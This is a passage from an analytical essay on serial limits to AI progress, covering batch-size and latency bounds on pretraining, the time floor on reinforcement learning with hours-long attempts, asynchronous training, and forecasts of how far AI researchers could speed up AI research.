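Nvidia's later NVL72 systems use fast links to connect 72 chips instead of eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not model them, but their figure for links between all chips suggests a gain of up to about 20-fold, though faster arithmetic would reduce it. They doubt that anyone will achieve the last row with technology like today's, because cutting the delay between chips tenfold would bring it close to the time a chip takes to read its own memory.

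Larger batches could extend the efficient range of training more than better hardware could. In the baseline simulation, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows with the cube root instead, as researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, the efficient range extends to about 3e33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this "rather optimistic". Zhang and colleagues' fit gives an exponent between these two, about 0.24, if data grows with the square root of compute.

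Developers can already train in fewer steps by increasing the batch size during a run. Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, starting with about 4 million tokens per step and doubling the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. After a final stage on another 50 billion tokens, this model had taken 43% fewer steps than one trained with the small batch throughout. Its loss was slightly lower (2.543 compared with 2.549), but it did slightly worse on a set of question-answering tasks. A third model used the largest batch from the start and took 75% fewer steps. Its loss was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch model's, a difference that a developer in a hurry would probably accept. Longer runs could save more by increasing the batch during training, because they would process a larger share of their tokens at the largest batch size. On the same schedule,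 a run of 4 trillion tokens would take about 70% fewer steps than with the small batch throughout.

Wider models with fewer layers would shorten every training step. Halving the number of layers halves the minimum time per step, and so quadruples the largest possible run of a given length. Zhang and colleagues found that widening a model and deepening it had similar effects on the critical batch size, so a wide model should not need smaller batches. However, there is little good evidence on how much quality a model loses when it is wide and shallow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the question and had to infer a typical shape from published models, in which the number of layers grows slowly with size.

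### Training repeatedly on the same text

These calculations assume that a model sees each piece of text about once. If developers run short of good text, they will have to reuse text many times. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that such reuse favours much smaller batches, and hence more steps.

Min trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters with repeated passes over fixed pools of 0.3 to 3 billion tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the number of passes and the other main settings to minimize loss on unseen text. With a pool of 1 billion tokens, the best batch size was about 262,000 tokens for all three models. The largest model reached a loss of 2.977 with that batch size and 3.124 with one eight times larger. Two published rules for single-pass training recommend batches 2.9 and 4.7 times as large as the best one.

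This is probably because the noise in small-batch gradients makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Late in training, the largest batch size gave a lower loss on the training text than the best batch size, but a higher loss on unseen text. Min tried to get the same benefit from large batches, for example by adding artificial noise or by training several copies of a model and merging them. None of these methods clearly and consistently worked, although training copies separately and combining them at intervals improved scores on test questions.

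Min treats chips and time as separate budgets. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had time for only 8,000 steps, it did best with a large batch on 64 chips. With time for 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 chips gave a better model than larger batches on more chips did by the same deadline.

Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. The fitted curves suggest about 214 passes through the text with batches of 6.3 million tokens, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step on 6,144 H100s, training would take 22.6 years, about 30 times as long as the nine-month economic ceiling. The run would use about 9e26 FLOP, only 2.6 times as much as Grok 3, so someone forecasting from compute totals would consider it nearly within reach.

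The 22.6-year figure is highly speculative, and Min presents it as an illustration. It is for a model 47 times larger than any in the experiments and a pool of text more than 3,000 times larger. The estimate of the best batch size comes from a curve that fits its 12 data points only moderately well. The experiments used only dense models, and sparse ones may behave differently.

The time per step is also far from a technical minimum. In Min's own simulation, eight times as many chips make each step 3.75 times faster, which would shorten the run from 22.6 years to about six. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency figure implies that 340 million steps would take at least 11 days for a 70-billion-parameter model with about 75 layers. Nobody has shown how to get close to that, but the number of steps is the same in both cases, so the gap between 11 days and 22.6 years comes from how developers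 divide the work among chips.

A developer would also be unlikely to finish all 214 passes, because the last ones add little. Min chose that number to bring the loss within 0.001 of the lowest the model could reach. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens, its loss fell from 2.996 after 12 passes to 2.977 after 20, so the final 40% of the training time lowered it by less than 1%.

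## Reinforcement learning when one attempt takes hours

After pretraining, developers usually improve a language model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, or rollout, might be a short mathematical answer or a programming project that takes hours. If the program waits for an eight-hour rollout before updating the weights, that optimizer step takes at least eight hours, while the fastest possible pretraining step takes a few milliseconds.

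### Why more chips do not shorten an attempt

A developer with enough chips can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but the model has to work through each attempt in order, because its next action depends on what it has just written and what its tools have returned. For example, it has to run a test before it can fix the failure. In the simplest kind of training, updates also happen one after another, because each batch of attempts should come from the model that the previous update produced.

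A language model needs far more sequential steps to write a text than to read it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the model processes all the tokens together in 96 sequential steps, one per layer. To write a text of that length, it must finish each token before starting the next, which takes 96 × 32,768 = 3,145,728 sequential steps. The forward passes take roughly the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, so a compute total barely reflects the difference.

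The hypothesis is that for many important problems, progress requires longer chains of sequential steps, and adding parallel computation is not enough. Liu and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, a developer can get an unbiased estimate of a model's performance only by playing out attempts step by step. Running more attempts makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't produce it sooner. Their theorems cover the general case of a problem rather than every instance, depend on a widely believed but unproven assumption, and apply to models that have finished training. Liu and colleagues looked for similar results about training and found none. The practical argument relies on much less theory, since tokens and tool calls plainly come one after another.

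### A floor on training time

If every update waits for attempts by the latest model, then

minimum duration = successive updates × time per attempt

For illustration, if an attempt takes 8 hours and training needs 1,000 successive updates, training takes at least 8,000 hours, or about 11 months, on any number of chips. That is longer than the 8.6 months that Emberson and Edelman calculated as the best length for a whole training run. With more chips, the developer could base each update on more attempts, which might reduce the number of updates needed, but only up to the critical batch size.

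### The cost in compute is a separate problem

Long attempts also use a lot of compute for each thing the model learns. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns something from every token, because it can compare its prediction with the real text. Ord puts the information at no more than 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits for most of training. A pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the grade carries

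−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The information in a pass-or-fail result peaks at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.47 bits at 90% success and 0.08 at 99%. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and he guesses about a million for the hardest tasks OpenAI's later model o3 could manage. On those tasks, reinforcement learning provides something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

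Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may not absorb all the available information. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hastily written web comment.

Developers can cover this cost by buying more chips, but more chips don't lower the time floor. Ord quotes Steve Newman's objection that a model training on month-long projects would learn very slowly, at one bit a month. Running 10,000 copies of the model in parallel could produce up to 10,000 bits a month, but the developer still couldn't use any of the final grades until the month was over.

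A run with a long time floor can still use little compute and money. Suppose each of the 1,000 updates in the 333-day example uses 1,000 attempts of a million tokens, and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. At the usual two FLOP per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, the million attempts take about 8e23 FLOP, or 0.2% of Grok 3's training compute. This estimate leaves out some extra computation that very long texts need. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a rough guess of 10 cents to a dollar per long attempt, which would put the whole run at a million dollars or less.

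### Patel's question

In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, offered a prize for explaining why reinforcement learning had not slowed AI progress. He recalled two reasons for expecting a slowdown. As tasks get longer, a model must work for days before anyone can see whether it succeeded, so each FLOP brings less feedback. Developers had also increased the compute for reinforcement learning by many orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and o3, and they could not quickly do so again. Yet progress seemed as fast as before, or faster. Both reasons are about compute, but Patel's question applies equally to the time floor.

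The usual evidence of fast progress is the growth in time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the 50% time horizon on software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore doubled about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be from about two to five months, even if the figure for o1 is exact.

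Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that these horizons measure tasks by how long a human takes to do them, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in one hour or need longer than the human.

A 50% success rate is also a low bar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work involves collaboration.

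Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that progress has stayed fast outside benchmarks. In OpenAI's data on its own research work, which Naam cites, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. By contrast, METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's internal data found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in development. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The two findings are compatible if models are improving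 quickly on well-defined tasks and slowly on messy ones, but then Patel's puzzle applies mainly to the well-defined tasks.

One reply to Patel is that developers have learned to get more out of the same chips. Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that fixing mistakes in training code could outweigh the slowdown from longer tasks. He repeats a story that an early GPT-4 run added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. Redwood Research doubts that such fixes matter so much, because even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. It expects many advances to add up to a continued steady trend, even though each one looks exceptional to the people working on it. This seems a good answer to Patel's worry about compute, but a model still can't learn from an attempt it hasn't finished, even with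 fewer bugs or more compute.

### Attempts have been short, and chips can write faster

Developers may not have reached the time floor yet. The table shows the minimum time for 1,000 successive updates at two writing speeds. The first, 50 tokens a second, is an assumption. The second, 580 tokens a second, is based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency figure of 9 microseconds per multiplication. At two multiplications per layer, a 96-layer model takes about 1.7 milliseconds per token.

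| Tokens per attempt | At 50 tokens a second | At 580 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 4.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 23 days | 2 days |
| 1 million | 231 days | 20 days |

Ord estimates that the first reasoning models made attempts of 10,000 tokens, and at that length the floor was too low for anyone to notice. It becomes a serious constraint at around a million tokens. If attempts lengthened in proportion to METR's horizons, and those horizons doubled every four months, attempts would grow from 10,000 tokens to a million in a little over two years. So the people who expected a slowdown may have expected it too soon.

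Faster writing could therefore postpone the problem considerably. Liu and colleagues recommend hardware designed for sequential speed, and mention Cerebras's very large chips, which keep data close to the processors. But faster chips speed up only the writing. If an eight-hour attempt consists of six hours of writing and two hours of waiting for software tests, writing 11.6 times faster cuts it to about two and a half hours, so a thousand updates would still take 105 days.

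### Training on attempts by older versions of the model

In synchronous training, the update waits for the slowest attempt in the batch, and much of the hardware may be idle until then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes this as a common problem with reasoning models. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the weights using whatever attempts have finished. But many of those attempts come from an older version of the model. Their staleness is how many updates that version is behind the current one.

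A system called AReaL also replaces the model partway through an attempt. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how AReaL interrupts unfinished attempts when new weights arrive, recomputes the stored intermediate results and continues. Several versions of the model may therefore write parts of the same attempt.

Measured speed-ups are modest. *Relax* (2026) puts AReaL's speed-up at up to 2.77-fold. *DORA* (2026) reports up to 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training, with no loss in learning, and *COPC* (2026) reports a 1.7-fold speed-up. These gains come mostly from less idle time. *LlamaRL* (2025) argues mathematically that the asynchronous design is faster on the same hardware, partly because generation and training run on separate chips and no longer have to share memory.

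For a developer with plenty of chips and very long attempts, asynchronous training could help far more, because the program can make several updates while one attempt is running:

minimum duration ≈ successive updates × time per attempt / tolerated staleness

If training works with attempts that are 16 updates old, the 1,000 updates in the earlier example take about 21 days instead of 333. If it works with attempts that are 64 updates old, they take about five days. These figures assume that an update based on old attempts is as useful as one based on new attempts, which is often false.

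*GAC* (2026) measured how much staleness lowers scores on seven reasoning benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 53.8% after synchronous training. At a staleness of 16, existing methods for coping with old attempts scored four to five points lower, while *GAC*'s own correction scored 53.7%. At a staleness of 32, uncorrected training with GRPO, a standard algorithm, collapsed completely. *COPC* reports that its method keeps its advantage at a staleness of 64, although most of the asynchronous methods it was compared with on search tasks collapsed late in training. Developers can apparently avoid most of the harm from staleness, at least on models and tasks like these.

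It is less clear that this would work for attempts lasting hours. A long attempt becomes more stale while the model is still writing it, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that training can drift towards shorter, easier examples as a result. This bias is bad for teaching long tasks, and *DORA* describes the longest attempts as often the most valuable. To address the problem, *DORA* keeps several versions of the model running at once, and its developers used it to train a model of about 500 billion parameters on thousands of chips. The method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reached its best score after 2 hours 54 minutes of training, less time than a single attempt in the eight-hour example. Because that run was so short, its tolerance of a 64-update delay is weak evidence about whether training can tolerate delays of a working day.

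Asynchronous training also leaves one serial limit in place: a model must finish an attempt before it can learn from the result and apply the lesson to a new attempt. With eight-hour attempts, a 90-day run allows this at most 270 times. Changing the weights mid-attempt, as AReaL does, relaxes the limit a little, but the model still has to continue from whatever its older version did in the first few hours.

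### Feedback before the end of an attempt

A grader can give partial credit instead of a pass or a fail. Each attempt then provides more information, so training needs less compute, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. If the score still arrives at the end of the attempt, the minimum time stays the same.

To lower the floor, the developer needs feedback during the attempt. One way to get it is to train a second model, usually called a critic or value function, to predict from the work so far how well the attempt will turn out. If the prediction improves after an hour of work, the training program can reward that hour's actions without waiting for the other seven. Liu and colleagues accept that cutting off the calculation like this limits the number of sequential steps and is useful in practice. However, it biases the estimates, and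 training on biased estimates isn't guaranteed to find the best behaviour.

A developer who only wants a better model may not care about that guarantee. The more practical difficulty is making the critic accurate, which takes completed attempts or a good understanding of what progress looks like. In programming, tests of individual components provide much of that understanding. In a research project, a poor choice in the first hour may look sensible until the final results come in, and the critic would reward it until then.

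### Learning long tasks from short ones

If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, developers can avoid most long attempts. Goedecke's interpretation of an Apple experiment suggests that they do. Models in the experiment failed at versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that need hundreds of moves. On his reading of the outputs, the models recognised how many moves the puzzle would take and declined to try, although they could do any smaller part of it or write a program to solve all of it. If so, they lacked persistence, which may take far less training than the skills themselves.

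METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 loosely fit this idea. If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, which means the model fails a fair number of short tasks and completes a fair number of long ones, so something other than length causes many of its failures. However, the estimate comes from very few long tasks, and METR considers its upper end to be noise.

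Ord is more pessimistic about transfer in general. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another, and he expects today's models to improve in the areas developers train them on and little elsewhere. But this concerns transfer between subjects, and a developer who wants a model to handle longer programming projects only needs transfer from short programming tasks. Ord also notes that leading developers don't usually publish the length of their training attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth in horizons came from practice on long tasks. The answer matters most for the longest projects, because if a model could learn to run month-long projects only by completing them at human speed, a nine-month training run would have room for only nine in a row.

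## Research as a sequence of experiments

Before a developer can train a better model, researchers have to find out what to change. They test ideas on small models, study the results, and put the best ideas into a later large run. When each test depends on the result of the last, the tests have to run one after another, and having more researchers or faster ones shortens some steps much more than others.

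### One research cycle

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. It describes a typical month at a leading AI company. Most of the company's compute goes to one large training run. Several teams share the rest, and each trains a small model about once a week. Between these experiments, researchers debug their code with even smaller runs. The teams then test promising ideas at larger scale, and the best ones go into the large run.

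| Stage | What sets its duration | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | Thinking, reading and discussion | Faster thinking, better judgement |
| Writing and debugging code | Programming work and short test runs | More labour, faster thinking |
| Small-scale experiment | The arithmetic required and the team's share of chips | More compute |
| Analysis | Thinking and discussion | Faster thinking, some extra labour |
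| Test at larger scale | Much more arithmetic, and a queue for chips | More compute |
| Inclusion in the next main run | When that run starts and how long it lasts | Shorter or more frequent runs |

Suppose the first five stages take 30 days: two to choose the idea, eight to write the code, seven for the small experiment, three for analysis and ten for the larger test. If AI agents write the code a hundred times faster, the cycle still takes about 22 days. If choosing the idea and analyzing the results also take no time, the cycle takes 17 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments, so it is less than twice as fast as before.

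Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that AI could make coding about 100 times faster, but expect research as a whole to become five times faster, because the company could use its chips differently. At present, several teams share the chips, since a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the company could give all its chips to the most important team for a while, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. They add gains of 1.2 to 2 times from choosing smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 times from wasting fewer runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 times from testing more in each experiment. They then subtract a little because copies of one AI may share blind spots. Together these guesses give 5.8, which they lower to 5.

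Giving one team all the chips helps only if its experiments then finish sooner, and small pretraining experiments should. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2e20 FLOP, or ten hours on eight chips that each deliver 4e14 useful FLOP per second. Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula for the critical batch size to models of about this size, and it implies about 12,600 optimizer steps. If the model has 24 layers, those steps take at least 11 seconds at Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency figure. Loading the data and evaluating the model would take longer than that, but a team with more chips could still finish in much less than ten hours.

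Other experiments are harder to shorten. A researcher who wants to know whether a new reinforcement-learning method works on eight-hour tasks has to wait for eight-hour attempts to finish. An idea that is ready a week after a three-month run begins may have to wait almost three months for the next run, unless the developer can add it partway through or during post-training.

### More researchers or faster ones

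Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Applied to AI software, it is:

rate of change of S = a × L^λ × S^(1−β)

The growth rate of software is a × L^λ × S^(−β), where S is the level of software, L is the number of researchers, and a is a constant. If β is positive, improvements get harder to find as software improves, so growth slows unless the number of researchers rises.

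The exponent λ, or parallel penalty, determines how much effort increases as the workforce grows. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers provide ten times the effort. If λ is 0.5, they provide only 3.2 times the effort, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as many researchers.

One reason for a λ below 1 is that two teams may try the same idea without knowing it. Another is that coordination takes time. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed a large operating-system project at IBM, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is known as Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a hundred people form 4,950. Brooks was writing about projects already under way, where extra people can do net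 harm for a while. Over several years, a larger workforce usually gets more done.

Waiting for results also limits how fast research can go. Suppose a line of research needs 20 week-long experiments, and researchers use the result of each one to design the next. One team would take 20 weeks. Ten teams could try ten variants each week and might find a better idea, but they would still need 20 weeks to run 20 experiments in a row.

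Researchers who think ten times as fast avoid these penalties. They have the same conversations and make the same mistakes in a tenth of the time, so they can provide up to ten times the effort. They reach that maximum only if their experiments also run ten times as fast. Otherwise, they spend a larger share of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds compute for experiments to the equation. It considers an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the simplest version of its calculation,

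speed of progress ∝ (number of researchers^λ × thinking speed)^α × (compute for experiments)^(1−α)

Forethought, a research organisation, assumes that λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5. With compute fixed, 30 times as many researchers make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times faster. Making them 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15. Forethought also considers surveys and other methods, and settles on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

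The formula puts no upper limit on how much research can speed up as thinking gets faster. If AI systems thought a million times faster with the same compute, it would predict progress a thousand times faster, even if every experiment still took a week. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up is limited if any part of the work stays at its old speed. Forethought acknowledges that its results depend on how easily labour can substitute for compute. The formula may be reasonable for moderate speed-ups, but it becomes less credible as thinking gets faster and waiting for experiments takes up more of each cycle.

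### How little is known about λ

Past progress is a poor guide to λ. If software and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, the equation requires that

growth rate of software / growth rate of researchers = λ/β

We can therefore estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. If the ratio is 1.2, a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25 fits the history exactly as well as a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5. But if the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold, progress becomes twice as fast in the first case and four times as fast in the second. Forecasters expect such a sudden increase when AI systems begin to do research.

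The best data Forethought found is Epoch AI's estimate of this kind of ratio, in which each doubling of computer-vision researchers came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Forethought uses a wide range for the penalty itself, which corresponds to λ from 0.3 to 1.2 if α is 0.5. Extra researchers might therefore mostly get in one another's way, or might even make one another more productive.

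Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many AI researchers would make progress three times faster, which is close to Forethought's 2.8. The agreement is weak evidence, because Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their figure by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do, while Forethought's comes from an assumed λ. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. The second increase is fiftyfold, so an exponent of 0.3 gives 3.2 times the effort, whereas 0.7 would give 15 times.

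It is also unclear whether a λ measured on people would apply to AI. Copies of one system could share notes instantly, which should make coordination easier, but they are more likely than people are to have the same idea at the same time. To measure λ well, economists would need a laboratory that suddenly hired or lost many researchers while its compute stayed the same, but AI companies have usually added staff and chips together.

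### A bet against Amdahl's law

Kokotajlo and Lifland define four milestones and guess how much faster software would improve at each than with human researchers alone. A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at AI research, and an artificial superintelligence is vastly better at every cognitive task. The last two columns of this table are arithmetic, and the final one uses Amdahl's formula.

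| Milestone | Speed of software progress | Time for a year of human-only progress | Most work that could stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 73 days | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 15 days | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 35 hours | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | 4.4 hours | 0.05% |

By Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guesses, human researchers with fixed compute would need about 4 years to get from the first milestone to the second, 19 to reach the third and 95 to reach the fourth. In their forecast, the speed-ups compress roughly a century of work into about a year.

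Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speed-ups require AI to accelerate practically everything. Besides designing and running experiments, AI research staff collect and clean data, write evaluations, supervise training runs, test for safety and judge informally how a model behaves. Training models for law or business may require experts in those fields. If AI gave no help with just 1% of the work, progress could be at most 100 times faster.

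Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection by pointing out that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research, even if the experiments took as long as before. Newman replied that research is not just the product of two factors. For example, if nobody can reliably tell good answers from bad ones in some subjective field, a company may struggle to improve its models there, however well it does everything else.

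Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the milestones rule out such gaps by definition, because an AI that is better and faster than the best human researchers at the whole job must also be good at whichever task would otherwise hold it back. His example was pure mathematics, which also involves many different tasks. If a huge number of copies of the thousand best mathematicians ran a thousand times faster, he would expect mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster. AI research, unlike mathematics, needs experiments, so he thinks the real limit is compute.

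Newman largely accepted this in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and he withdrew the claim that unautomated tasks would limit progress after each milestone. But he added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because a superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at nearly everything, and people would have to build it without its help.

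If the superhuman coder is defined broadly, the objection no longer implies a limit on the speed of progress after that milestone, but it makes early dates for the milestone harder to defend. Forecasters often date the milestone by extrapolating scores on tidy programming tasks, and those scores are weak evidence of how well an AI would handle the messy parts of research.

### How far judgement can stretch compute

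Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for limited compute. Researchers who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22% of the usual rate, making overall progress about seven times faster instead of 30. They then multiply by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. After a deduction for lack of diversity, they get a speedup of 26 times.

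The survey behind the 22% had six respondents, all AI safety researchers. Their median estimate was that with a tenth of the compute, they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research on the largest models needs more compute. At 60%, the speed-up would have been about fourteenfold instead of sevenfold.

A second method gave a speed-up of 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland found the agreement reassuring. It started with a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for better researchers, so the two methods are not fully independent. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses for each source of speed-up, gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The five employees'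 guesses for separate sources also multiplied to a higher figure, 14 on average, almost three times their direct estimate. This is a reason to be wary of the fivefold figure for a superhuman coder, which also comes from multiplying separate guesses.

Greenblatt thinks better judgement could get far more out of the same chips. He guesses that a typical employee of an AI company uses compute ten times less effectively than the best one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would use compute 10 × 10, or 100, times as effectively.

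This extrapolation depends heavily on the starting figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. Squaring 3.25 gives a gain of about 11, not 100. Neither calculation shows that the same gains continue beyond the best humans, although Greenblatt sees no sign of them shrinking within the human range.

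Better judgement can also save time by helping researchers avoid experiments that would fail, but they still have to wait for the experiments they do run to end. At the 250-fold speed in the table, AI researchers would have to make a year's progress in 35 hours, so any chain of experiments they relied on would have to finish within that time.

### SlowCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland try to make large speed-ups more intuitive by imagining slow researchers instead of fast ones. They compare three AI companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and uses 10 million H100 chips for a year. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than NormalCorp's median, and only a week to work, so it has about 50 times as many chips during that week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers of the highest quality, who think so fast that they experience 50 years of work in a year.

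Greenblatt, the main author, expects SlowCorp to achieve no more in its week than NormalCorp could in about a tenth of a year. He argues that if slower, fewer and weaker researchers reduce progress at least tenfold, then faster, more numerous and better ones should increase it by a similar factor. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress twenty times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a smaller gain has to explain why extra speed would stop helping much just above the pace of today's researchers.

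One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced labour against compute. A farmer with a hundred times less water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times more water on the same land would hardly help. Greenblatt doubts this explanation, because the compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without reaching an obvious balance point. However, researchers had years to adapt their methods to that growth, whereas SlowCorp has only a week.

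Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to disregard the time that computation takes. They ignore SlowCorp's difficulty in spreading its work over many chips and don't let AutomatedCorp run computations that last for decades. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate the value of labour, but it removes serial delays from the comparison.

Those delays would affect both companies. By the scaling used earlier for dense models on H100s, an efficient one-week run can use only about 1e26 FLOP, compared with 2e28 for a three-month run. SlowCorp would therefore struggle to train a large model even if its staff were brilliant. Readers who expect SlowCorp to fail may do so partly for this reason, which doesn't support expecting AutomatedCorp to succeed. To AutomatedCorp's researchers, a week-long experiment feels like almost a year, and a three-month training run feels like more than 12 years. They could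 work on theory, planning and other experiments in the meantime, but they would still have to wait for the result.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a 52-fold speed-up on a task in which the model must make training code run faster, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress.

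The gap is not very surprising, because the speed-up on such a task depends on how slow the starting code was, and engineers have already optimised the code a company uses for its largest runs. Even a real 52-fold gain in one part of research would make the whole process only 1.24 times as fast if that part had taken a fifth of the time.

Other figures from Anthropic are also smaller the more closely they measure overall progress. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but are probably too high, according to the update. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving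 its models, described earlier, was only about twofold.

If coding took half of researchers' time and became four times faster, Amdahl's formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.6. The figures therefore fit the idea that experiments and decisions now limit the pace of research. They would also fit if much of the extra code had little value, or if employees overestimated their gains, and the published data cannot separate these explanations.

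OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which would need less human direction, by March 2028.

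According to OpenAI data reported in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents spent most of their effort on coding, evaluation, troubleshooting and monitoring, and little on high-level planning. Each intervention can leave the agent waiting for a person. A one-hour task takes all night if the agent gets stuck in the evening and the researcher answers the next morning.

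Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose along with the use of coding agents and reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's available compute also grew substantially, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. The same problem makes λ hard to estimate. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's success figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that how long agents run does not measure how much useful research they produce.

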